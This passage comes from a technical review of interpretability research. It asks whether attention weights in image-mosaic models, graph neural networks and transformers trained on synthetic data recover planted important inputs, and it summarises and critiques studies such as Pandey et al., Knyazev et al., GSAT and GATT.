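The test with points in a plane shows that these failures can happen. For a more realistic test, Pandey and colleagues built mosaics from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Cars, planes and birds were the foreground, and the other seven categories were the background. The researchers generated 40,000 mosaics of nine photographs each, kept 10,000 for testing, and used convolutional networks for both parts of the model.

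With softmax weights, accuracy was 95.0%, and the right photograph received the highest weight in 79.8% of cases (FT), compared with the 11% expected by chance. The gap between accuracy and FT means that in at least 15% of cases, the model answered correctly while giving the wrong photograph the highest weight.

When a model answered correctly but attended to the wrong segment, its attention weights were usually spread out. This suggested making the weights sparse, so that only one or a few segments get any weight. Four ways of doing this were tried.

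Sparsemax replaces softmax by choosing the non-negative weights, summing to one, that are closest to the scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced the method and described its selection as more compact and interpretable. Spherical softmax squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares. An entropy penalty keeps softmax but adds a loss term that is smallest when one segment has all the weight.

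In the last method, hard attention, the classifier processes each segment separately during training instead of using an average, and the attention weights determine how much each segment counts in the loss. With nine segments, training the classifier takes about nine times as much compute. During testing, the classifier receives only the segment with the largest weight.

They ran every method in two versions. One averages the segments themselves, which for photographs means blending the pixels, and the other averages features from a hidden layer of the focus network. They repeated everything on a dataset of points in a plane, with three classes and 3,000 training mosaics. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for the version that averages the segments.

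| Method | Photos: accuracy | Photos: FT | Photos: FT, hidden features | Points: accuracy | Points: FT | Points: FT, hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 86.2 | 98.9 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 99.1 | 77.3 | 87.9 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 98.6 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 71.8 | 89.1 |
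| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 12.1 | 10.6 |

### What sparsity repairs

Sparsemax raised FT by almost 12 points in the main test on photographs, with no loss of accuracy. Pandey and colleagues conclude that it can improve interpretability even where accuracy hardly changes. This comparison supports that conclusion, but in the other three, sparsemax and softmax were within a point of each other on FT. The photograph results are also averages of only two or three runs, with no figures for the spread. Averaging hidden features instead of segments raised softmax's FT by 6 and 9 points in the two datasets.

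The entropy penalty reduced the average number of photographs with a weight above 0.01 from 4.2 to 3.5, as intended, but it didn't improve FT, which stayed at 80%. This isn't surprising, because the penalty is equally small whichever segment gets all the weight.

Sparse weights make one of the failures harder, because a model that puts all its weight on a single segment can't learn from the plain average of nine. But sparse weights don't prevent elimination. A model can put all its weight on the car if there is one, on the plane if there is one, and otherwise on a background photograph, which its classifier labels "bird". Its weights are then as sparse as they can be, its accuracy is 100%, and its FT is 67%. Sparsemax, an entropy penalty and hard attention all allow this solution.

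Nor can sparsity create a correct focus function where the model family has none. (Spherical softmax is a partial exception. If the background scores 0, squaring gives a large weight to scores of −5 as well as 5, which could rescue the triangle example.)

The results that look like the worst failure, hard attention's 97% accuracy and 12% FT on the low-dimensional data, can't both be right under the testing rule that Pandey and colleagues describe. If the classifier receives only the segment with the largest weight, it receives the foreground in 12% of cases. In the rest it receives a background segment, and with three equally common classes, elimination can add at most another 33 points. Accuracy therefore can't exceed about 45%.

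Using the weighted average in testing would explain little of the result either, because on average only 1.2 segments had a weight above 0.01. Both hard-attention figures for FT are close to the 11% expected from a random pick. An error in matching weights to foreground positions would also produce figures near 11%. So it would be unwise to cite this row as evidence about hard attention, although Pandey and colleagues partly rely on it when they advise against the method.

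In text models, attention can fall on hidden vectors that have already mixed the words, a further problem that the mosaics avoid by design. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained BiLSTMs and transformers with attention over such vectors, using film reviews and news topics. As they made the weights sparser, the weights correlated less with post-hoc attributions for the words. They suspect that sparsity encourages a model to spread the information from each word over several hidden vectors. Their data had no planted ground truth, so the result only shows how well two imperfect measures agree, but attention to a few hidden vectors clearly isn't the same as attention to a few words.

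### Changing when each part learns

A more direct remedy for a classifier that learns too soon is to change the timing. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that hard attention and softmax averaging, which they call soft attention, have opposite problems. Under soft attention, the pressure to improve the focus is strong early and then fades. Under hard attention, when the weights are nearly equal, the classifier sees mostly background segments with arbitrary labels, so it learns slowly and gives the focus network little to learn from. The pressure to improve the focus grows once it is partly right.

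They therefore trained with soft attention first and then switched to hard attention. They scored each method by the share of cases in which the foreground weight and the probability of the right class were both above 0.8. On mosaics of five CIFAR-10 photographs, this share was 37% with soft attention, 38% with hard attention and 59% with the combination, for the same computing time. Accuracy was 75%, 63% and 77% respectively. But on mosaics of 20 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the combination scored 67%, the same as soft attention alone.

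A third loss function did slightly better than the combination on the CIFAR-10 mosaics, with 62% and an accuracy of 78%. It runs the classifier on every segment and averages the resulting probabilities, which takes a lot of computation when there are many segments.

A more recent version of the idea applies to transformers, where the query and key matrices in each attention head produce the scores, and the value and output matrices turn the attended tokens into a prediction. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analysed a one-layer model on planted sequences and simulated different ratios between the learning rates of these two pairs of matrices. When the query-key pair learned 100 times faster, almost all the weight went to the relevant tokens. When it learned 100 times slower, the weights stayed close to uniform. The loss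 went to zero in both cases, as in the small example above.

They then trained small transformers on three real datasets with relevance annotations and multiplied the query-key learning rate by 20 to 100. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the share of cases where the annotated answer received most of the attention rose from 13% to 43%. The F1 score rose only from 56.1 to 56.9.

Deleting the tokens with the most attention also changed the SQuAD predictions more than before, by 0.53 instead of 0.38. This result concerns which tokens the model uses, while the annotations only record what people consider relevant. On a grammar task the same measure rose from 0.24 to 0.30, but the first figure has a margin of error of 0.14. Vashisht and Ramaswamy themselves warn that sharper attention isn't necessarily a trustworthy explanation. The method addresses the timing problem but doesn't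 stop a model from identifying a class by elimination.

### How often it happens

The failures in the plane are single demonstrations, so they don't show how common such models are. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) provide better evidence in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, because they trained each model configuration 100 times. Each input is an unordered collection of 250 items. In the basic task, a collection is positive if it contains at least one item of a special type. The two harder tasks have two special types. In one, a collection is positive if both are present (AND), and in the other, if exactly one is (XOR). The researchers built a version of each task from each of three kinds of item (random four-number vectors, handwritten digits and single-cell measurements), which gives nine combinations.

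For each combination, they took the five configurations with the best validation accuracy. The mean AUROC of the attention weights ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, so the weights usually carried some information about the special items. But the AUROC varied a lot between runs. In the basic task with random vectors, every run reached 100% validation accuracy, yet the best and worst AUROC within one configuration differed by 0.74.

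Perfect weights wouldn't reach an AUROC of 1 on that task, because the special and ordinary items overlap. The two types are two standard deviations apart, which limits any score based on single items to 0.92, so the mean of 0.75 is somewhat better than it looks. A model can also easily learn the task from the plain average, since about half the items in a positive collection are special. Haab and colleagues describe the weights of the bad runs as nearly uniform over much of the data, which is consistent with the models having learned from the average.

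As a remedy, they train 20 models and average the attention weights. When the models included different configurations, the share of results with an AUROC below 0.65 fell to zero in seven of the nine combinations. In the AND task with random vectors, it fell from 69% to 15%.

Averaging can work even when every model is wrong. In the triangle example, each linear model overlooks one class, but different runs may overlook different classes. If each class is overlooked in a third of the runs and has a weight of 0.95 in the others, its average weight is 0.63 and FT is 100%, so the averaged weights would identify the planted segment every time. That would help a biologist looking for the cells that matter. But the averaged weights wouldn't describe any individual model, because each still recognises one class by elimination.

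*CAR-MIL* (2026) adds a training term based on counterfactual changes to attention and tests it on collections of handwritten digits, where the generator records which digits support the label and which count against it. The attention weights matched this record more closely than those of the comparison models, and predictions also improved.

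## Graphs with known important nodes and edges

The segments of a mosaic aren't connected, so a model can only weight them one by one. A static graph has both nodes and edges, and researchers have planted importance in each. Training often settled on the wrong weights when the importance was planted in nodes. In the experiments with edges, much of attention's apparent failure to track importance came from how people combined the weights of different layers.

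### Counting green nodes and triangles

Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, designed two counting tasks in which every node has a correct weight. In COLORS, each node of a random graph is red, green or blue, and the network has to give the number of green nodes, $N_{\text{green}}$. The correct weight is

$$a_i^* = \frac{1}{N_{\text{green}}} \text{ for a green node}, \qquad a_i^* = 0 \text{ for any other node}.$$

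In TRIANGLES, the network counts the sets of three nodes that all have edges to one another. If $T_i$ is the number of triangles that include node $i$, the correct weight is

$$a_i^* = \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}.$$

When two triangles share an edge, the two nodes on that edge belong to both triangles and have a correct weight of 1/3 each, while the other two nodes have 1/6 each.

Knyazev and colleagues call these weights heuristic, but there is a good argument for them. The paper also defines a removal score,

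$$r_i = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|},$$

where $y$ is the network's prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ its prediction without node $i$. Deleting a green node lowers a correct count by one, and deleting any other node leaves it unchanged. Deleting node $i$ in the second task destroys exactly $T_i$ triangles. For a network that always counts correctly, the removal scores therefore equal the correct weights in both tasks, so planted importance and used importance coincide.

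In COLORS, attention works in three steps:

1. A learned vector $p$, with one number per colour, gives each node a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights.
2. The network multiplies each node's vector by its weight and drops the nodes whose weight is below a threshold. An older method, top-k pooling, keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead.
3. The remaining layers process the nodes that are left and add up the results.

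The correct weights always sum to one, so the weighted green nodes add up to the same total whether there is one green node or ten. The later layers have to get the count another way, most simply from the number of nodes left, so it matters a lot which nodes the network drops.

Knyazev and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 4 to 25 nodes and tested them on similar graphs, graphs of up to 200 nodes, and large graphs that also contained new colours. The table gives average results for two kinds of network: GIN, which adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, and ChebyNet, which also uses averages over more distant neighbours. In the supervised version, an extra loss term penalises attention weights that differ from the correct ones.

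| Network | Accuracy, similar graphs | Accuracy, large graphs | Accuracy, large graphs with new colours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN without attention | 96% | 71% | 26% | 0.99 (removal scores) |
| GIN, top-k | 99.6% | 17% | 9% | 0.75 |
| GIN, threshold | 94% | 13% | 11% | 0.72 |
| ChebyNet, top-k | 100% | 11% | 6% | 0.79 |
| ChebyNet, threshold | 80% | 16% | 11% | 0.67 |
| GIN, threshold, supervised | 100% | 96% | 89% | 0.998 |

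Without supervision, the attention weights reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.79. Removal scores from a network without attention identified the green nodes almost perfectly, so the task itself wasn't the obstacle. Attention also made GIN less accurate on large graphs, where it was right 71% of the time without attention and 13% or 17% with it. Guessing among the eleven possible counts would be right 9% of the time.

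The accuracy and AUROC in the second row can't be compared directly because they come from different data. The 99.6% accuracy is for graphs like those in training, while the AUROC of 0.75 covers all three test sets, on which the same model's accuracy averages about 42%. The weights may have been correct for familiar graphs and wrong for colours absent from training. They may also have been wrong everywhere but done little damage on small graphs. Top-k pooling usually worked best when it kept nearly all the nodes, and a network that keeps every node can still count the green ones. In either case, near-perfect accuracy on familiar graphs did not indicate that the weights would fail on other graphs.

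### A hundred starting points

Knyazev and colleagues traced most of the variation between runs to the starting values of the attention vector $p$. They trained models on COLORS from 100 random starting points and measured how close each initial $p$ was to the ideal direction, $(0, 1, 0)$, which gives a high score to green alone. Among the runs they plotted without supervision, only the one with a near-ideal start reached high accuracy. Extra training didn't help the others, and the researchers never saw a model recover from badly initialised attention. Once the attention was right, though, the other layers could recover from poor starting values.

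They count an initial vector as good if its cosine similarity to the ideal vector is above 0.5. A random vector has a 25% chance of meeting this threshold with three colours and about a 2% chance with sixteen. Most real networks compute attention from vectors with far more than sixteen entries. When the researchers used larger inputs to the attention, its AUROC mostly stayed between 0.6 and 0.8.

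Accuracy over all the test graphs came close to 100% only when the AUROC of the attention weights was close to 1, and was already much lower at 0.99. This makes sense because the task requires an exact count. In a graph with 10 green nodes and 190 others, an AUROC of 0.99 could mean that two of the others outrank every green node. A threshold that keeps all the green nodes would then also keep those two, giving a count of 12 instead of 10.

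The paper explains why a bad start is so hard to undo. Let $f_i(w)$ be the vector of node $i$, computed with learned parameters $w$. The network passes on $Z_i = a_i f_i(w)$, and the gradient it uses to improve those parameters is

$$\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial w} = a_i\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w}.$$

A node's attention weight scales its influence on training as well as on the output. Suppose the initial scores are 0.5 for red, −1 for green and 1 for blue, and a graph has three red, four green and three blue nodes. Each blue node then has a weight of 0.187, each red node 0.113 and each green node 0.025. The rest of the network learns mainly from the red and blue nodes and adapts to them. Moving weight to the green nodes may then make the predictions worse in the short run, because the later layers haven't learned to use them. With a threshold of 0.03, one of the values used in the experiments,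 the network drops the green nodes, so their vectors have no influence on training.

(This differs from the mosaics, where models with poor weights were still accurate. In COLORS, a badly started model stays stuck with low accuracy.)

In the plotted examples, the supervised models all reached perfect accuracy, and a bad initialization only slowed them down. So the network can represent the correct weights and keep them, but the count alone is too weak a training signal for it to find them reliably.

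The correct attention weights for real data are unknown, so Knyazev and colleagues also tried a substitute. They trained a second network without attention, computed its removal scores on the training graphs, and trained the attention weights to match those scores. This gave an AUROC of 0.999 on COLORS. The method is practical, but the resulting weights are informative because they copy how much another network relies on each node.

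The TRIANGLES results are less informative about attention. Without supervision, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.77, but the same networks gave the right count for only 47% to 67% of graphs, even at the original size. The removal scores of networks without attention reached only 0.77 to 0.79. Supervision raised the AUROC to 0.97 in the stronger network but left one version of GIN at 0.76.

In a third dataset, handwritten digits are turned into graphs of up to 75 patches, and the patches with any ink count as important. ChebyNet with top-k pooling classified 93% of clean digits correctly, but its AUROC for ranking the important patches averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.37. An average near chance with such a wide spread means some runs ranked the patches well and others ranked them almost backwards. A backwards ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, because the empty patches around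 a digit also outline its shape.

### House edges and infection paths

Attention weights can also belong to edges, as in a graph attention network (GAT). Each layer computes a node's new vector as a softmax-weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, so every edge has one weight per layer.

Two synthetic graphs have become standard tests for edge importance. BA-Shapes is the static benchmark on which Zhao and Zhang based their growing houses. A node's label is its position (top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses), and the important edges are those in the houses. The Infection data consist of a random network of 5,000 nodes, a few of them infected. Every other node's label is its distance to the nearest infected node, and the important edges are those on the shortest path between the two. Researchers test only nodes with a single shortest path, so that each has one correct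 answer.

Earlier studies that used attention as a baseline took the average of an edge's weights over all layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this average ignores how information travels through the network. They illustrate it with a two-layer GAT trained on infections, and the edge from node 40 to node 27. This edge can affect the prediction for node 27 in two ways:

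- In the second layer, node 27 takes in node 40's vector directly, with a weight of 0.25.
- In the first layer, node 27 takes in node 40's vector with a weight of 0.9. The result then has to pass through the second layer, where node 27 gives its own vector a weight of 0.25.

The second route contributes $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, so the total is

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475.$$

The average over layers would be 0.575. That difference alone is harmless, but averaging can also change the order of the edges. If the edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers (an invented figure), its average would be 0.9, and it would rank above the edge from 40 to 27. But its second-layer weight affects only the final vector of node 40, not that of node 27. Its first-layer weight does affect node 27, but only after multiplication by 0.25, so its total is 0.225. The average is also the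 same whichever node's prediction is being explained.

Shin and colleagues call their method GATT. For a target node $v$ and a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} c_{jv}^{(m)}\, a_{ij}^{(m)}.$$

Here $a_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the edge's weight in layer $m$. The factor $c_{jv}^{(m)}$ is a sum over all routes from $j$ to $v$ through the later layers, where each route contributes the product of its weights. In the last layer, the factor is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise. The method needs no training and has no settings.

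The next table compares the two readings for three-layer networks. GATv2 is a later version of GAT that can rank neighbours differently depending on which node receives their vectors.

| Network and data | Accuracy | AUROC, average over layers | AUROC, GATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 95.7% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GAT, Infection | 92.7% | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 97.1% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
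| GATv2, Infection | 99.9% | 0.47 | 0.86 |

Each row describes one set of weights from one trained model. Averaging GATv2's weights on the Infection data would lead to the wrong conclusion that an almost perfect model has uninformative attention. In that row, GATT also beat all seven post-hoc attribution methods in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.82.

### How much of the gain is closeness

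Some of GATT's advantage may come from favoring edges near the target, regardless of what the network learned. These edges have more routes to the target and pass through fewer later weights, so GATT tends to score them higher. In the Infection data, the correct path always ends at the target, so a method can do fairly well by preferring nearby edges.

Suppose a target has three neighbours, each with two further neighbours, and every attention weight is the same. GATT then gives the three inner edges equal scores, higher than those of the six outer edges. The AUROC is 0.88 if the infected node is one step away and 0.61 if it is two steps away, both above chance even though the weights contain no information.

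GAT's 0.998 is far above either figure, so its learned weights must help to pick out the right path. Whether GATv2's learned weights also help is less clear, since it scores 0.86. Running GATT with equal weights on the actual test graphs would show how much the learned weights add. Shin and colleagues' random baseline doesn't show this, because it assigns random scores directly to the edges and so doesn't favor nearby edges.

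Their tests on real networks gave similar results. They changed one edge's attention score at a time and correlated GATT with the resulting fall in the model's confidence, which measures used importance. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.18 for the average over layers. A simplified version that adds up an edge's weights everywhere it occurs, without multiplying by the later weights, reached 0.77. For GATv2 on the same data, GATT's correlation was only 0.10.

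Shin and colleagues used an unusual intervention, setting an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax to avoid giving the network an input unlike anything in training. This doesn't remove the edge, and it increases the edge's weight if the score was negative.

So the AUROCs in the table are good evidence against averaging over layers, but weaker evidence that attention in graph networks is a reliable explanation in general. In the examples Shin and colleagues plotted, the weights of a third architecture, SuperGAT, distinguished the planted edges less clearly than those of GAT and GATv2, especially on the Infection data.

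### Neighbours with the same label

*How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (Kim and Oh, 2021), which introduced SuperGAT, defines the correct attention weights differently. It assumes that a node should divide its attention equally among itself and the neighbours that share its label, because a neighbour with another label can mislead a network that predicts labels. If three of a node's four neighbours share its label, the correct weights are 0.25 for each of those three and for the node itself, and zero for the fourth neighbour.

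Kim and Oh compared these targets with the weights of trained GATs on Cora and other real networks, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Softmax gives every neighbour some weight, so by their formula the divergence is infinite whenever a node has a neighbour with a different label. In practice, a small value has to replace the zeros in the targets. They tested GAT's original attention function and a dot product like the one in transformers. The dot product matched the labels less well in the last layer, and the mismatch grew in deeper networks. They conclude that the original function is better at learning which neighbours share a label.

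But the plots also include perfectly equal weights, and the original function's divergences look much like those. Equal weights require no learning, and they are close to the target wherever most neighbours share a label. In the example above, they would be 0.2 each. The result therefore shows that the dot product moved away from the target, but it is weak evidence that the original function moved towards it.

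SuperGAT also trains its attention scores to predict whether two nodes share an edge. To find out when this helps, Kim and Oh generated 144 graphs with ten classes, controlling the average number of edges per node and the share of neighbours with the same label. The lowest share is 10%, which is what chance would give with ten classes, so the edges carry no information about the labels. The best attention function depended on both quantities, but the choice made no difference when nodes had many edges and a high share of same-label neighbours. The paper uses these graphs to compare accuracy. They would also be useful for checking the attention weights, because equal weights are a poor choice when most neighbours have different labels.

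Other changes to training can make the weights more faithful. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) studied networks that coordinate groups of agents, and added a penalty for spread-out attention. With the penalty, attention gave the most faithful explanations of the methods compared. Pandey and colleagues' entropy penalty also concentrated the weights in their mosaic experiments, but it didn't move them to the planted segment. The two results are compatible because the first concerns which inputs the network uses, while the second concerns which inputs were planted as important.

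### Attention under an information limit

Graph stochastic attention (GSAT) builds the search for important edges into training. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, designed it for tasks with one label per graph. It works as follows:

1. A graph neural network reads the whole graph and gives each edge a probability $q$, using a sigmoid.
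2. During training, GSAT keeps each edge with that probability and drops it otherwise.
3. The same network, with a different last layer, predicts the label from the edges that remain.
4. The loss adds a penalty for every edge whose probability differs from a fixed value $r$, usually 0.7:

$$q\,\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}.$$

Keeping an edge with probability 0.7 adds no penalty. Always keeping it adds a penalty of 0.36, and always dropping it adds 1.20. Training should therefore push a probability towards 1 only if the edge improves the prediction by more than the penalty, and leave the others near 0.7. Randomly dropping those other edges limits how much information they can pass on. Only the order of the probabilities is meant to indicate importance. Counting every edge above 0.5 as important would select most of the graph.

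Miao and colleagues tested the ranking on planted patterns. In BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a house or a cycle, which determines its class, and GSAT reached an AUROC of 0.99. The harder Spurious-Motif dataset has three classes, each with its own pattern, but in the training data the rest of the graph is also correlated with the class. With GIN as the underlying network, GSAT's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.74 and then 0.72 as this misleading correlation grew stronger.

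Those models classified only 53%, 49% and 44% of cases correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. With a more powerful network called PNA, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 as the correlation grew, while the accuracy fell from 69% to 57%. An explanation can evidently match the planted pattern better in a model that predicts worse. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) builds on GSAT to handle this kind of data.

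When Miao and colleagues used the probabilities directly as weights instead of randomly dropping edges, the match with the planted patterns fell more than after any other change they tried. They suspect that ordinary graph attention may be hard to interpret for the same reason, since it also lacks this randomness.

They also have a theoretical argument. GSAT approximates the goal of choosing a subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

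$$I(G_S;Y) - \beta\, I(G_S;G),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $Y$ is the label, $G$ is the whole graph and $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit. They prove that the planted pattern achieves the maximum if the pattern determines the label (apart from random noise) and the label determines the pattern. This looks like a guarantee that the explanation will be correct. It isn't one, because other subgraphs can achieve the same maximum.

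### Explanations that only carry the answer

Networks like GSAT have two parts, an extractor that selects part of the graph as the explanation and a classifier that predicts the label from that selection. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation can omit the evidence for the label even though the classifier receives nothing else. The extractor reads the whole graph, so it can compute the label and then select an irrelevant part of the graph as a code for it.

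Their main example is a dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and its label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, with no edges. These two nodes are always present, so their planted importance is zero. But an extractor could count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier would then reach 100% accuracy just by reading the selected node's colour, even though the explanation would never include a red or blue node.

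The code is also arbitrary. If you swap the meanings of green and violet in both parts, the model is just as accurate, so two runs could give opposite explanations for the same prediction.

Such a code scores as well as a genuine explanation on Miao and colleagues' objective. Suppose there are two equally common classes. A planted house or cycle carries one bit of information about the label and one bit about the graph, so it scores $1 - \beta$. The choice between a green and a violet node carries the same amounts, so it also scores $1 - \beta$. GSAT's actual penalty may even be lower for the code, because keeping all six edges of a house with certainty adds about 2.1 to the penalty, while keeping one edge adds 0.36.

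Azzolin and colleagues prove that a code of this kind can achieve the lowest possible error and loss in GSAT and four related models, assuming an extractor that makes clear-cut selections. The proof establishes that this solution exists, but not how often training finds it, so they also trained several models in the ordinary way. The table shows results for GSAT and SMGNN, another model with an extractor and a classifier. "Rejected" is the share of explanations that failed a new test, which keeps the explanation, restores various other parts of the graph and checks whether the prediction ever changes.

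| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | 59% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99% | 87% |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 95% | 2% |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | GSAT | 84% | 0% |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | SMGNN | 83% | 4% |

The failures can happen unintentionally, but they don't happen in every case. SMGNN selected green and violet nodes in RBGV and background patches in the digit data, where its AUROC was 0.43. On the same digit data, GSAT selected the digit and reached 0.83. The researchers tuned the models to give small explanations, which probably makes codes more common than under the original settings.

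Neither a high nor a low rejection rate is conclusive. The test can reject a faithful explanation if the altered graph is so unusual that the model's prediction changes for that reason alone. It also can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation. GSAT got its perfect result on the sentences by selecting the entire sentence every time.

Older tests missed more misleading explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT to explain its RBGV predictions with green and violet nodes, and it was still 99% accurate. A common test, which deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same, rejected only 12% of these explanations. For example, if only the green node is left from a graph with a negative label, there are no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes therefore don't outnumber red ones, and the extractor selects green again. The prediction stays negative,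 so the explanation passes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, had already found that the existing measures of faithfulness aren't interchangeable.

Planted patterns such as houses and cycles may be an unusually favourable test for these models. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), training them amounts to looking for the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the whole graph. The paper shows that in tasks based on such patterns, these subgraphs share important properties with faithful explanations. In RBGV the label depends on a comparison between two counts, so no small part of the graph contains the evidence. A good AUROC on BA-2Motifs is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations can be trusted when the task requires counting or comparing.

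## Token sequences generated by known rules

In the experiments so far, the graphs were part of the input. Researchers can also use a hidden graph to generate a sequence of tokens, where each edge runs from one token to a later token that depends on it. They can then train a transformer on the tokens alone and test whether its attention weights recover the edges.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that attention weights track input importance under certain conditions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can perfectly predict strings of brackets with attention weights that don't reflect the rule that generated the strings.

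### Sequences with hidden parents

Nichani and colleagues first fix a graph over the positions of the sequence. Each position has at most one parent, which is always an earlier position, and the graph is the same for all sequences. The generator then writes each sequence in three steps:

1. Draw a new transition table $\pi$, which gives the probability of each token after each possible parent token.
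2. Fill the positions from left to right. A position with a parent gets its token from the parent token's row of $\pi$. A position without one gets its token from the table's long-run frequencies.
3. Draw the last token uniformly at random, and draw the target from that token's row of $\pi$.

The table changes every time, so the model can't memorise it. To predict the target, the model has to estimate from the sequence what tends to follow the last token, which means it has to identify which positions are parent and child.

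Suppose each even position has the position before it as its parent, and the sequence is B A A C B B A C A. The pairs are BA, AC, BB and AC, followed by a single A. C followed A both times that A was a parent, so C is the best guess. Two attention layers can work this out. In the first layer, each even position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to the positions whose copied token matches its own, here positions 4 and 8, and averages the tokens there. Both are C. (When the parent is always the previous position, this mechanism is an induction head, which interpretability researchers have also found in language models.)

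The planted edges should therefore appear in the first layer's weights. The second layer's weights instead indicate which earlier pairs matter for this prediction. For example, the pair BA has an edge but is irrelevant when the last token is A.

### Why training finds the parents

For the proof, Nichani and colleagues simplify the model so that training changes only two tables of numbers. The first, $A^{(1)}$, has one score for each pair of positions, so the first layer's attention weights are the same for every sequence. It starts at zero, which spreads each position's attention equally over itself and all earlier positions. The second, $A^{(2)}$, scores pairs of tokens in the second layer and starts by giving matching tokens slightly higher scores.

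How strongly training raises the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ then depends on

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x_i \mid x_j)}{\mu_\pi(x_i)}\right] - 1,$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\mu_\pi(x_i)$ is its long-run frequency, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tables and sequences. If $j$ is the parent of $i$, this is exactly the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far they are from being independent. For any other earlier position, $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two mutual informations, one between token $i$ and its parent and one between token $i$ and token $j$. Token $j$ is related to token $i$ only through the parent, and information can't increase along such a chain. The parent therefore has the largest value.

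Suppose the alphabet has two letters and each position's parent is the one before it. Each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and 0.1 in the other half. Then $g$ is 0.64 for the parent, 0 for the position two back and 0.41 for the position three back. The parent's score grows fastest, and softmax shifts attention weight to the parent until the other positions have almost none.

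The even split between repeating and alternating sequences is essential. If every sequence favoured repeats, the formula would give 0.80 for the position itself and 0.64 for its parent, so the attention weight would go to the position instead of the parent. Predicting a repeat of the last letter would then be right 90% of the time without any knowledge of the graph. The theorem excludes this case by requiring all transitions to be equally likely when averaged over the tables.

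It has several other conditions:

- Every transition has some minimum probability, the parent's token makes a real difference to the child's, and swapping the names of the tokens doesn't change how likely a table is.
- More than a negligible share of positions have a parent.
- The sequence contains enough nearly independent examples. Nichani and colleagues measure this by dividing the length by the largest number of childless positions in any one tree of the graph. For 20 positions in a chain the result is 20, but if 18 positions all depend on the first, it is only 1.1.
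- Training uses unlimited data and adjusts $A^{(1)}$ first, then $A^{(2)}$.

Under these conditions, the weight on the true parent ends up within about $1/T$ of 1, where $T$ is the length of the sequence. A position without a parent keeps its equal weights. If position 2 has no parent, it would give position 1 a weight of 0.5, so a large weight near the start of a sequence doesn't always indicate an edge.

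The experiments relax some of these conditions. Nichani and colleagues removed the built-in restrictions from a two-layer model and trained it on 20 random graphs, with 20 positions and 3 kinds of token. The average weight on the true parent was 0.84, compared with about 0.14 if all weights were equal. A more standard transformer, with a small feed-forward network between its attention layers, also roughly reproduced the planted graphs. But in the random graph, its parentless positions attended to the first token, which had no planted importance for them. Language models also put large weights on the first token.

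If a token has several parents, one head isn't enough. In the experiments with two or three parents, each head learned to attend to a different parent. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) extends the theory to such graphs and describes how this can fail. Several heads may attend to the same parent and leave another with almost no attention, so a ranking by weight would miss a real dependency.

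### Brackets that cancel

Wen and colleagues used strings in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. A program can check this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. The top bracket determines which closing bracket may come next, so it is the planted important token, and pairs that have already closed are irrelevant.

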